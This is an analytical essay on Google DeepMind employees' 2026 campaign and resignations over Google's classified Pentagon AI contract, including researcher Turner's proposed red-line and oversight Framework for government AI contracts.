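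He probably contributed, but the effect looks small. Only one unnamed former official connected the doubts to the brief, and the officials already had an older reason for them. The newspaper's headline, "Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor", does not suggest that Google was in danger of losing the work. On 10 March, the day after the employees filed, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, announced that Google would provide AI agents to the department's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks. In the same interview, reported in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), he said he was also talking to Google about classified networks. Michael had presumably planned the announcement before the brief appeared, so it does not prove that nobody minded the brief. But Google signed the classified deal only seven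 weeks later.

Such doubts may not even help employees who want Google to refuse the Pentagon's business. They give the Pentagon a reason to look elsewhere, but they also give Google a reason to prove that it is reliable if it wants the contract. Google gave up any veto and agreed to adjust its filters on request, which could serve that purpose, though nothing shows that the brief led to those terms.

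### The Framework goes to Hassabis

Any delay was useful only if somebody at Google used the time, and Turner tried to. After the lunch on 17 March, he spent about a week trying to get the Framework to Hassabis through layers of management. On 1 April he gave up on that and messaged Hassabis directly.

Hassabis replied, telling Turner to have two senior people in DeepMind's policy team evaluate the Framework. Turner sent it to them, but neither replied. When he reminded them a few days later, one referred him to more junior staff. The junior staff seemed excited when he spoke to them about a week after that, but said he would not hear back for months. He returned to the senior pair, and one asked him to come back with updates as the situation developed. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline for new contract terms was 8 July and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer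 questions, but got no reply. Google signed the contract 26 days after his first message to Hassabis.

Turner does not know what went wrong and accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication. Perhaps the policy staff already knew that the Pentagon would reject anything like the Framework. Officials had said in February that they would not compromise on "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). That would have been a good reason to reject the proposal but a poor reason not to answer it, since a short refusal would have been enough.

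The episode shows that an ordinary researcher at DeepMind could reach its chief executive, which few outsiders could have done. It gives less support to Hassabis's argument for a seat at the table. He had a written proposal on a safety issue and asked for an evaluation, but his senior policy staff apparently never gave one. He may have taken advice on the contract from other people without Turner knowing.

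Some evidence suggests that Google asked the Pentagon for limits. On 16 April, while Turner was waiting, The Information reported that Google had proposed contract language to prevent the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Bangor Daily News (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the report. These were the two subjects of the February petition. Both appear in the signed contract, but only in a statement that the system "should not" be used for them.

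Google may have asked for a binding clause and failed to get it, or it may have proposed the weak wording from the start. If it asked for a binding clause, employees could have influenced its opening position without finding out. Turner also heard that one senior person, whom he does not name, was working hard to stop the deal. But OpenAI had claimed the same two limits for its own contract in February, so Google had a commercial reason to ask for them, whatever its staff thought.

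### The letter to Pichai

The report of 16 April led to the last protest before the signing, a letter on Monday 27 April in which employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports more than 600 signatures, many from DeepMind; other counts from that day are slightly lower. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed. A third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

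The signatories argued that Google cannot see how its models are used on a classified network, so only refusing all classified work could guarantee that the models did no serious harm there. Quartz (2026) reports that they also wanted a way to evaluate future military deals. Turner thought a ban on classified contracts was the wrong restriction, since the Framework would have allowed some of that work, but he signed because he preferred a poorly chosen restriction to none.

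The letter came too late to be a fair test of internal pressure. *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (Bloomberg, 2026) appeared just after noon in Washington, and Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day. That was four or seven hours later, depending on whether the source meant Washington or California time, and Google was unlikely to abandon months of negotiation in an afternoon. The petition to Dean and the cross-company letter are better evidence because employees sent them two months before the signing and asked for less, but they still did not get what they asked for.

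Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in Britain who signed the April letter, told Bloomberg that the main response to staff concerns had been to encourage people to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) quotes Andreas Kirsch, who wrote the day after Google signed the contract that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at DeepMind and wondered how he was supposed to do his work. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but the contract did not change.

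### The drone contest

Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest is better evidence for people who favour staying. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), Google told the government on 11 February that it was pulling out, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg saw records that mention an internal ethics review before the decision. The contest was plainly about weapons, since its later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination".

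A Google spokesperson instead said publicly that the company wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective", and did not address questions about an ethics review. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints Bloomberg's story at length. Their disappointment suggests that others at Google made the decision, but does not show whether the main reason was ethics or a shortage of staff.

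Google withdrew 15 days before Turner posted in the DeepMind channel and almost four weeks before the court brief, so his campaign could not have caused the withdrawal. The wider Homeland Security petition was already circulating, but it concerned different contracts. If the ethics review was decisive, people inside Google achieved through a routine procedure something that hundreds of signatures later failed to achieve.

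Those reviewers may also have been stricter than Anthropic. Anthropic decided that the work did not cross its red lines and entered the same contest during its dispute with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon did not select it. A researcher who wanted to keep AI out of drone swarms might therefore have done more good on Google's review panel than at Anthropic, despite Anthropic's better reputation.

The withdrawal also bears on Turner's argument that insiders with real influence would have something to show for it. Nobody outside Google and the Pentagon seems to have known about the decision until Bloomberg reported it on 28 April, eleven weeks later. Insiders may have stopped other projects that have never become public, so outsiders should be less confident that staying achieves nothing. This does little to defend the classified contract, though, because its reported terms are public and weak.

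### Project Maven and what changed

The employees who protested in 2026 hoped to repeat the result of the 2018 protest over Project Maven. Google's software for the project labelled objects in drone footage so that analysts could narrow down possible targets. It did not choose targets or order strikes, according to the Center for Public Integrity, but many employees feared that it would lead to automated killing. About 4,000 signed a petition and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire in March 2019.

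The protest also affected a bigger deal. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Google withdrew from bidding for the contract in October 2018. The first reason Google gave was that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI Principles, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it was giving up less than $10 billion.

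| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main petition | About 4,000 | More than 600 at signing, about 1,000 a week later |
| Share of Alphabet's workforce | More than 4% | About 0.5% |
| Known resignations | At least 12 | 2, counting Turner |
| Value of the contract | A few million dollars | Up to $200 million |
| Google's decision | Did not renew | Signed |

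Current and former employees told Fortune that staff had lost much of their power since then. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and said companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said technology workers had never organised very well because employers had usually treated them well. She also thought Google had learned from Maven. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find each other.

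Google has also become more willing to punish protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It kept quiet about the Pentagon deal, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal or even about the letter opposing it.

These changes help explain why fewer people signed. Turner had to build his petition from a list of people who had clicked on a heart, which would have been an unusual way to organise at Google in 2018. The job market is a less convincing explanation for the AI researchers, because competitors were trying to hire them throughout 2026. A researcher with a better-paid offer from another lab has less to fear from a layoff than an ordinary engineer.

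I would not expect 4,000 signatures to have stopped the 2026 contract anyway.

In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by giving up a few million dollars, and nobody in government was threatening to blacklist it. In 2026 it would have had to weigh the same number of signatures against the risk of being treated as Anthropic was. Maven shows that employees can win when the company loses little by giving in, and the drone contest fits that pattern.

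The 2018 victory also eroded while many of the people who won it were still at Google. The Next Web lists the steps. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon launched a Gemini chatbot for all its personnel in December 2025 and added the AI agents in March. By April, Google could describe the classified deal as an amendment to an existing contract. Each step made the next look less like a change of policy, and the staff who stayed after Maven do not seem to have stopped any of them.

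### Allies outside the company

Turner got less help from people outside Google, who had no job there to lose, than from people inside it. Yoshua Bengio's office told him that it would not make a statement and gave no reason. Turner also appealed to Stuart Russell's association, whose interim director, Mark Nitzberg, first told him that members would vote by the night of Thursday 26 February. If two-thirds agreed, Russell would sign a statement for the association, and otherwise he would sign one personally. On Thursday there was no poll, and Nitzberg said the association would have to act after Anthropic's deadline. By Friday Turner had learned that neither Russell nor the association would act.

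Turner says Nitzberg's reasons kept changing. Turner accepted that time was short, but not the last reason, that Anthropic had now spoken for itself and did not need the association's support. Microsoft and Protect Democracy both found ways to support Anthropic more than a week later. While Turner waited for the poll on Thursday, a four-hour workshop in the same building discussed how to make AI red lines enforceable. When the organisers asked what the biggest obstacle was, the answer was a lack of political will.

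Russell, Dean and the association do not appear to have replied publicly to Turner's account. The association may have had legal or financial worries that it did not share with him. Google has defended the contract without discussing the Framework. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

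A statement from the association would probably not have changed Pichai's mind. But its silence counts against the idea that employment keeps people in AI safety quiet. Turner, who worked at Google, said more about its negotiations than Russell and Bengio, who were free to say whatever they liked.

### Whether a refusal would have mattered

Even if the campaign had persuaded Google to refuse, the Pentagon would still have had advanced AI on its classified networks. By 19 February Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, according to Axios, and OpenAI signed its deal eight days later. Other companies also took over the Maven work, and The Next Web reports that Palantir's part of it has since grown to $13 billion.

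Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have bought from someone else, but answers that Google "could have walked away". His point is partly moral, since a company can refuse to do something even if a competitor will do it. He also thinks that a second refusal, from a company of Google's size, would have encouraged the rest of the industry to be more independent. The Pentagon seems to have thought that punishing one company could make others more compliant. One official conceded to Axios that the dispute with Anthropic had helped to "set the tone" for talks with its competitors. By the same reasoning, a refusal that Google survived could have made other companies bolder.

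Google had good reason to think it would survive being blacklisted. When Google signed, Anthropic had been on the blacklist for two months and was still in business, partly because, as a commenter on Turner's essay pointed out, Amazon and Google had kept selling it computing power. Anthropic had taken its risk without knowing whether they would. Google is much larger and had seen the result, although the administration could have retaliated in other ways, such as through the monopoly cases. Being useful to the military would not have protected Google, since the Pentagon had relied on Claude to sort data and identify possible targets and cut Anthropic off anyway.

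Refusing would have done less to gain time for new laws. Two days after the signing, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI.

Google also had an option between refusing the deal and accepting the terms it signed. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes how OpenAI renegotiated its contract to include limits on domestic surveillance and remained a Pentagon supplier. Those limits may be weaker than they look, but Google could have asked for similar ones without being the first. Two months of internal pressure did not get its employees even those. OpenAI's managers had faced anger from customers as well as staff.

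## What the resignations achieved

By late October 2026, four people had resigned from Google over the Pentagon contract and said so under their own names. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were about to. The resignations kept the contract in the news for months after Google signed it. They do not seem to have changed the contract's terms, and their effect on hiring is too small to separate from DeepMind's other troubles.

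### Who left, and what they objected to

René Mayrhofer resigned first. He had been Google's director of Android security before becoming a principal engineer, according to TelecomLive's *Google’s Android security head resigns*. He circulated a farewell note dated 18 May inside the company, then posted it on his blog. He says it spread much further than he expected.

The Pentagon deal was only one of his complaints. Business Today quotes him as writing that management had quietly abandoned its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy. He also objected that nobody inside Google was debating or explaining such decisions. He called himself a pacifist who had long ago decided not to work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare", and he argued that what the current US government calls lawful had repeatedly turned out to violate international law. He agreed to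 stay until 31 August to hand over his projects.

Turner left on 9 June. In July he published his long essay and a shorter opinion piece in Transformer. Google does not appear to have answered either man's complaints in any detail.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that would route power through electricity grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) traces her doubts to Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI tools to Israel. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her protest lasted nearly six months, until her last day on 20 October.

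In a letter to colleagues, Liguori urged them to "stay human". She wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would do more good than harm. She could imagine AI helping to cut waste and protect ecosystems, but not in the present world or with the general-purpose systems that companies were racing to build.

Reports conflict about when Andreas Kirsch left. Kirsch, a research scientist, said the day after Google signed that he felt "incredibly ashamed". In June, Business Today wrote that he was leaving for reasons similar to Mayrhofer's. But Turner's essay in July called him a current employee, as did *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) in August. EconoTimes, citing the BBC, says he resigned in early October. The June report may have been a mistake, or Kirsch may have considered leaving then and stayed for the summer. He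 told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not meaningful or sufficient for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings.

The BBC gave no total for the others. *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026), an Israeli account of the BBC's report, says current and former staff doubted whether anyone could verify that a human was really overseeing the AI at critical moments. They also thought today's models were not safe enough for military use. Many were afraid to say so because their contracts forbid them to criticise the company in public.

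If so, four is probably an undercount, since outsiders can't tell someone who leaves quietly over the contract from someone who leaves for more money. But Turner, Kirsch and Liguori all criticised Google publicly while they worked there, and none has reported being punished for it, so the clause may frighten people more often than Google enforces it.

Google told the BBC that it has a process for reviewing such contracts and employees have channels for raising concerns. This does little to address Kirsch's objection, because the review process is part of the governance he considered inadequate. Turner had used those channels, and DeepMind's senior policy staff had stopped replying to him.

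### Jeff Dean's start-up

Jeff Dean's departure on 5 August was a much greater loss to Google than any of these, but nothing public connects it to the contract. He left with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, to found Discovery Loop. The company plans to automate scientific research by having AI propose and run experiments, evaluate the results and try again. GeekWire presents the move as a return to Dean's old wish to work at a startup. He told graduating students in June that he "got the itch to join a startup in 1999", which is how he came to Google.

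Some people suspected another motive. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI industry watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that the Pentagon deal may have contributed both to Dean's exit and to Hassabis's change of role the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Dean's decision could "potentially" be related to the contract. Neither man cited anything Dean had said about his reasons. An unnamed Google employee told Field that losing Dean felt like "a blow for morality and basic human decency within Google", though this doesn't explain why he left.

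Turner had just published an essay saying that Dean should leave, but he did not claim that the contract was the reason. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the departures of Dean and his colleagues were unrelated to Hassabis's move (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026), but that doesn't settle whether the contract influenced either decision.

It is reasonable to wonder whether Dean left because of the contract. He had signed the pledge, opposed mass surveillance and backed Anthropic in court. But he stayed for 100 days after Google signed the contract, and he founded a company with Google as an investor. He might have done both even if the contract disgusted him, but he might also have simply wanted to run a start-up.

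Even if the contract was Dean's private reason for leaving, his exit put little pressure on Google to change it, because he made no public demand. His exit also does not show whether Turner's plan would have worked, since that plan depended on a threat made before Google signed. By August, the deal was three months old and Dean had a new company to build, so Pichai probably could not have kept him by reopening the deal.

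### The terms of the contract

The contract does not appear to have changed. On 24 October EconoTimes still described the deal as allowing any lawful government purpose. Citing the BBC, it said the agreement "imposes limits" on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons by requiring appropriate human oversight and control. This wording sounds firmer than the unenforceable "should not" that journalists quoted in April, but it covers the same subjects and uses the same test. It is more likely a loose summary of the old clause than evidence of a new one.

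Google and the Pentagon could have amended the contract without telling anyone. But the BBC had asked Google about people resigning because they thought Google's oversight was too weak. If Google had obtained a binding limit since April, it would have had an excellent reason to say so.

These resignations were unlikely to change the terms. Google could have decided alone before signing, but an amendment would need the Pentagon's agreement. Google also had no prospect of getting most of these people back. A binding clause on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have given Turner much of what he asked for. Stronger oversight might have satisfied Kirsch, but it would not have satisfied Mayrhofer, who refuses to work for any military that wages offensive war. Liguori also objected to the Israeli contract and, by October, to the kind of AI DeepMind was building.

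That does not make their reasons any worse. Someone who thinks the whole enterprise is harmful should probably not pretend that one clause would fix it. But a company that might make concessions to keep its staff needs to know which concessions would be enough, and two of the four would have needed far more than a better contract.

The Framework set out in great detail what Turner wanted from Google, but Google could manage without him, so his resignation did not make the proposal any harder to ignore.

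### Recruitment and retention

DeepMind really is finding it harder to keep people. The talent-data firm Zeki compared how many researchers and advanced engineers several AI labs hired with how many they lost. Fortune reported its figures in August:

| Company | Period | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
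| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

For every 100 people DeepMind hired in these jobs, it lost about 8 in 2023 and about 50 in the summer of 2026. The dates make it difficult for critics of the contract to blame the increase on its signing. The latest figure should not include Turner, who left in the second quarter of 2026, Mayrhofer, who did not work at DeepMind, or Kirsch and Liguori, who resigned after Zeki had published. It could include people who left over the contract without saying so, but nobody has counted them.

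The comparison with other labs is also weak evidence. The figures are for 2025, before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" terms from anyone, so Anthropic's refusal of those terms cannot explain its lead.

Zeki also found that, of the people who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic's popularity is consistent with researchers avoiding military work, but about two-thirds of that period came before Google signed its contract, and OpenAI had its own classified Pentagon deal for half of it. A researcher concerned mainly about the contract would have gained little by moving to OpenAI.

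The staff who spoke to Nolan gave more ordinary explanations. They cited competitors' offers of cash and shares, and frustration at falling behind, particularly in AI that writes code. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins, to Anthropic. Nolan does not connect either departure with the Pentagon, and treats the dispute over defence work as a separate problem that arose at the same time.

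Google responded to the departures with money. One engineer told Nolan about big retention and equity bonuses for some staff, and about an earlier round of pay rises when Meta was trying to hire AI researchers. A spokesperson said that talent moves regularly between technology companies. If management believes that people leave for better pay, it will respond to more departures by raising pay, and a resignation over the contract will influence it only if the person says clearly that money was not the reason. All four said so, but four is a small number for a company of Google's size, and none of their departures would delay Gemini.

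Better evidence on recruitment would come from people who turned DeepMind down. Google presumably knows how many candidates rejected an offer before and after April, and may have asked them why, but it has published none of this. Outsiders have only scattered remarks, such as the young engineer's comment under Turner's essay, and people who write such comments may never have applied.

### Colleagues who stayed

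The resignations did not lead to the attempt to unionise DeepMind's London staff, though news reports often mention the two together as if they had. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported the union bid on 5 May, almost two weeks before the date on Mayrhofer's note. Johnston was more accurate when he told Field that both the departures and the union effort were consequences of the deal.

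The later resignations also look more like responses to the contract than to the earlier resignations. Liguori stopped work in April, before anyone else had publicly quit, and around the same time Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Turner's essay may have made it easier for them to leave in October by showing that a former employee could criticise Google at length without obvious legal trouble, though neither appears to have said that it did.

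The resignations probably did more to inform people. Google had not announced the deal to its staff, and Mayrhofer complained that nobody was discussing it, so some of his Android colleagues may have learned of it from his farewell note. Turner posted about Hassabis on his last day, and he writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that many employees expressed their disappointment. This effect is small, but a resignation clearly caused it.

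But Google also lost the employees most willing to object. By the end of October, Turner, Kirsch, Liguori and Dean had all left, and each of them had spoken out about military AI under their own name while working there. The employee who talked to Field called Dean one of the few powerful people at Google who would still speak out, and asked, "Who knows what we will sell out next?" Turner had also done much of the work of finding sympathetic colleagues and writing to them one by one. Anyone who wants to oppose Google's next military contract from inside will have to start that work again, with fewer well-known allies.

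Liguori had already stopped working, and Turner says he could no longer do his job. A critic too demoralised to work is not much use to an internal campaign, so Google's remaining dissenters may have lost less from the four resignations than the list of names suggests.

### Public attention

The resignations had their clearest effect on press coverage. The departures of Kirsch and Liguori gave the BBC and the Intercept a reason to return in October to a contract signed in April, which would normally have been old news by then, and outlets in Israel, China and elsewhere repeated the story. Mayrhofer's resignation had a similar effect in June, when eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) and articles in several other trade publications reported his note. By August, Axios was listing public resignations over the Pentagon deal among the pressures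 on Google, alongside delayed models and the loss of researchers to competitors.

Turner's exit has an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) is dated 15 July, the day he published his essay. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. The entry is evidence that news of the resignation spread quickly, but not that any government took an interest.

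The publicity could still matter later. Legislators drafting limits on military AI could now ask several former insiders to explain what is wrong with "all lawful use" terms, and these people no longer need their employer's permission to testify. Nobody has yet traced a bill, an inquiry or a change in Pentagon policy to the Google resignations. Anyone making that claim would also have to account for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began earlier and was far more prominent.

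### Warnings and specific objections at other labs

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also resigned publicly in 2026, and their cases help show whether it matters how specific a complaint is. Mrinank Sharma's complaint was among the vaguest. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which had developed defences against people using AI to make biological weapons. In February he published his letter telling colleagues that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remark that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Gizmodo mocked the letter as an expression of deep concern about "something". Sharma may have had good reasons for his discretion, but even a sympathetic manager at Anthropic could not have worked out from the letter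 what to do differently.

Jacob Coxon's warning in September was clearer and reached far more people. But he was describing a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither company could end by changing one policy. Huamani reports that Anthropic had recently announced steps to put safety ahead of speed where they conflict. The announcement came before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to his resignation. The best evidence that he achieved something is that several safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed much of what he said.

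Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay in February, the same week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI reasons to manipulate users who had confided in its chatbot, and she suggested other ways to pay for free access. She objected to a specific decision and made clear what she wanted, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Entrepreneur covered her resignation as part of a wave of departures that included Sharma and two xAI co-founders, whose reasons it did not give, and a specific complaint like hers can easily get lost in such coverage.

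The closest parallel to the Google resignations is Caitlin Kalinowski's from OpenAI, where she led work on hardware and robotics. She resigned in early March over the company's Pentagon deal, saying that OpenAI had not thought hard enough about surveillance without judicial oversight or lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. OpenAI did strengthen the wording of the deal, but her case does not show that resigning over a specific objection can change a military contract. Sam Altman had announced the changes several days before she left, in response to angry customers and to employees who still worked there.

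None of these resignations, vague or specific, seems to have won a concession from the company, though there are too few cases to prove that precise demands are useless. Precise objections are easier to check. Readers can compare what Turner wanted with the reported terms of Google's contract, but it is unclear what would count as Anthropic having listened to Sharma. OpenAI's critics got their changes because they asked for something specific when the deal was only a few days old and OpenAI still had customers and staff to lose. The people who resigned from Google could be just as specific, but Google had already signed its contract, and by resigning they had given up the one thing it might have made concessions to keep, their work.

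## Proposals that do not rest on individual conscience

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner compares Anthropic, which kept its commitments under pressure, with DeepMind, which did not, and concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". He does not conclude from his campaign that more safety researchers should resign or that more should stay. He admits that the alternatives to relying on ethical individuals look poor, and calls Congress "a potted plant in the corner". But if the outcome depends on who is running a company when the pressure comes, it makes sense to look for controls that would still work under worse leadership.

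Turner's Framework is one attempt to avoid relying on individual conscience. DeepMind's London staff are trying to form a union, and other people hope for whistleblower protection or legislation. All of these still require some courage from somebody, but less than Turner asked of Jeff Dean.

### What the Framework would bar and allow

Turner published his proposal as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), with "The Company" in place of Google's name. It has two rules, one on targeting and one on profiling.

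The targeting rule bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets, even with non-lethal force, unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. Turner defines "appropriate", which no report of Google's contract does. An identifiable person must form an independent judgement about the target, the danger to bystanders and the laws of war. A system that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them does not meet this standard, even if a human nominally approves each one.

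The profiling rule bars the company's AI from turning bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people unless investigators have already singled them out for reasons specific to them. The rule covers data that an agency has bought from a broker, which closes the loophole in "all lawful use" terms that worried legal experts. An agency would also need a judge's approval to profile US citizens, US permanent residents, or anyone on American soil. Other people get less protection. In a war zone, the military could use the AI to identify previously unknown people, but any attack on them would have to satisfy the targeting rule.

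The Framework allows missile defence, logistics, translation and most cyber operations. It also allows research and development on autonomous systems, as long as nobody deploys them against real targets. This is looser than the 2018 pledge, whose signatories promised not to support even the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Even if Turner had won everything he proposed, a signatory might still have had to worry about breaking the pledge.

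Turner made other compromises. The Framework exempts ordinary cloud computing, so Google could have kept selling storage and processing power to the immigration agencies whose conduct prompted his campaign. The version he showed to senior colleagues covered only governments in the Fourteen Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that does not include Israel, so it would not have affected Project Nimbus, the contract that first troubled Sofia Liguori.

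The strictest part limits where the models run. For work that might involve targeting or profiling, the company would have to host the model itself or keep a live connection to it, and be able to cut off a user within 72 hours. Isolated military servers would get only narrow models, such as a translator, with other abilities removed and a licence that expires after a year. Turner accepts that a determined government might restore the missing abilities, and asks only that doing so be more trouble than it is worth.

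The Pentagon would not have agreed to this, or to the Framework's refusal to accept "all lawful use" as a standard. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January strategy, describes how the strategy treats testing and contracting checks as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. So the Framework's practical use was to set out when Google should walk away, and Google's leaders would still have had to be willing to do it.

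### The Review Body

A seven-person Review Body would judge contracts against the two rules. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that serve government customers, and one would be an outside specialist, such as a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict. Turner gave Google's cloud division its two seats to soften its opposition. Those two members would recuse themselves from reviews of their own team's contracts.

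Most contracts would go ahead at once and be checked afterwards. A contract that might involve targeting or profiling would wait for up to ten working days. The company could then sign unless the body had objected or issued a written hold, which could add ten more working days. The full wait could therefore last four weeks, although Turner describes delays as capped at ten days. The period starts only when the body confirms that it has complete documents, and the body decides what counts as complete, so it could delay the start.

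The body could object to a contract but not block it. The chief scientist or the chief executive could overrule the objection with a written explanation. Once a year, all AI staff would learn how many times this had happened and at what level, but not which contracts were involved or what the explanations said. Had the Framework been in force in April, Google could still have signed the Pentagon deal, and most of DeepMind might have waited months to learn that an objection had been overruled.

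Other provisions work faster. An employee assigned to a government project could ask whether it complied and get an answer within ten working days. If leaders had overruled an objection, the company could not make that employee continue. A member who resigned over the handling of a finding could tell all AI staff the general reason without asking permission. If four of the seven members resigned together, the body would lose its quorum, and every sensitive contract would have to wait until the chief scientist had filled enough seats, which could take up to 30 days. This is the closest the members come to a veto over a contract, though Turner does not present it as a power of the body.

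Google could abolish the body, but only after giving all AI staff 30 days' written notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Cutting the body's budget or leaving seats empty would require the same notice and disclosure. Turner wanted to prevent anyone from weakening the body as quietly as Google had weakened its 2018 principles.

No outsider could enforce any of this, because it would be company policy. A chief executive who abolished the body would face angry employees but probably no lawsuit. The limits written into customers' contracts would have more legal force, though perhaps not much more. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which sit outside the standard federal contracting rules. According to Lawfare, the protections and the means of settling disputes in such a deal depend on what the two sides negotiated.

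The Framework therefore depends on people inside the company, some of whom must be ready to object, refuse work or quit. It would spare them much of what Turner had to do. He spent weeks finding out who agreed with him and guessing what Google was about to sign, whereas the Review Body would have had the contract.

### One chief scientist

Turner made the chief scientist "the single root of trust" because he was already relying entirely on Dean. He writes that the proposal assumes only that this person stays reasonable long enough to fill the seats. But the chief scientist could also remove a member at any time by writing an explanation to the others, and could overrule a finding without consulting the chief executive. A chief scientist who lost his nerve after the first year could still do a lot of damage.

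Turner dealt better with the risk that the chief scientist might leave. If he did, the body's chair would inherit his powers, so the chief executive could not take control by appointing a more pliable successor. Dean left in August, so if Google had adopted the Framework in the spring, someone he had chosen would now be running it. But Dean had shown no interest in heading the body when Turner suggested it, and the succession rule would only help if someone first took the job.

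In his essay "Trust is not Governance", Andreas Kirsch independently reached the same conclusion as Turner about personal trust. He has also posted a timeline of DeepMind's attempts to govern itself. An independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of the sale to Google in 2014, but the company effectively abandoned it after one informal meeting in 2015. The timeline ends with the Pentagon contract, which Kirsch regards as the test of Hassabis's later decision to rely on trust instead.

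Hassabis could defend himself with the first half of the same timeline. He doubts that boards do the right thing in a crisis, and DeepMind's ethics board did not last long enough to face one. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. These are good reasons to doubt that a board can overrule a determined company. Turner's design mostly avoids this problem because its board would not have to overrule anyone. Its four full-time staff and notice rule would make it much harder to forget about than DeepMind's 2015 board, but it would probably still fail to persuade the company at the time.

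Later, in the summer, Hassabis himself called for a standards body within the US government, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. This plan relies far more on outsiders than Turner's does. It would not have affected the Pentagon contract, though, because the testers would examine what a model can do regardless of who buys it, and in this case the buyer was the government.

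### The union drive

DeepMind's London employees began organising in February 2025, when Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. On 5 May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal became public, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* reports that the workers wanted a restored ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, independent ethics oversight, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage.

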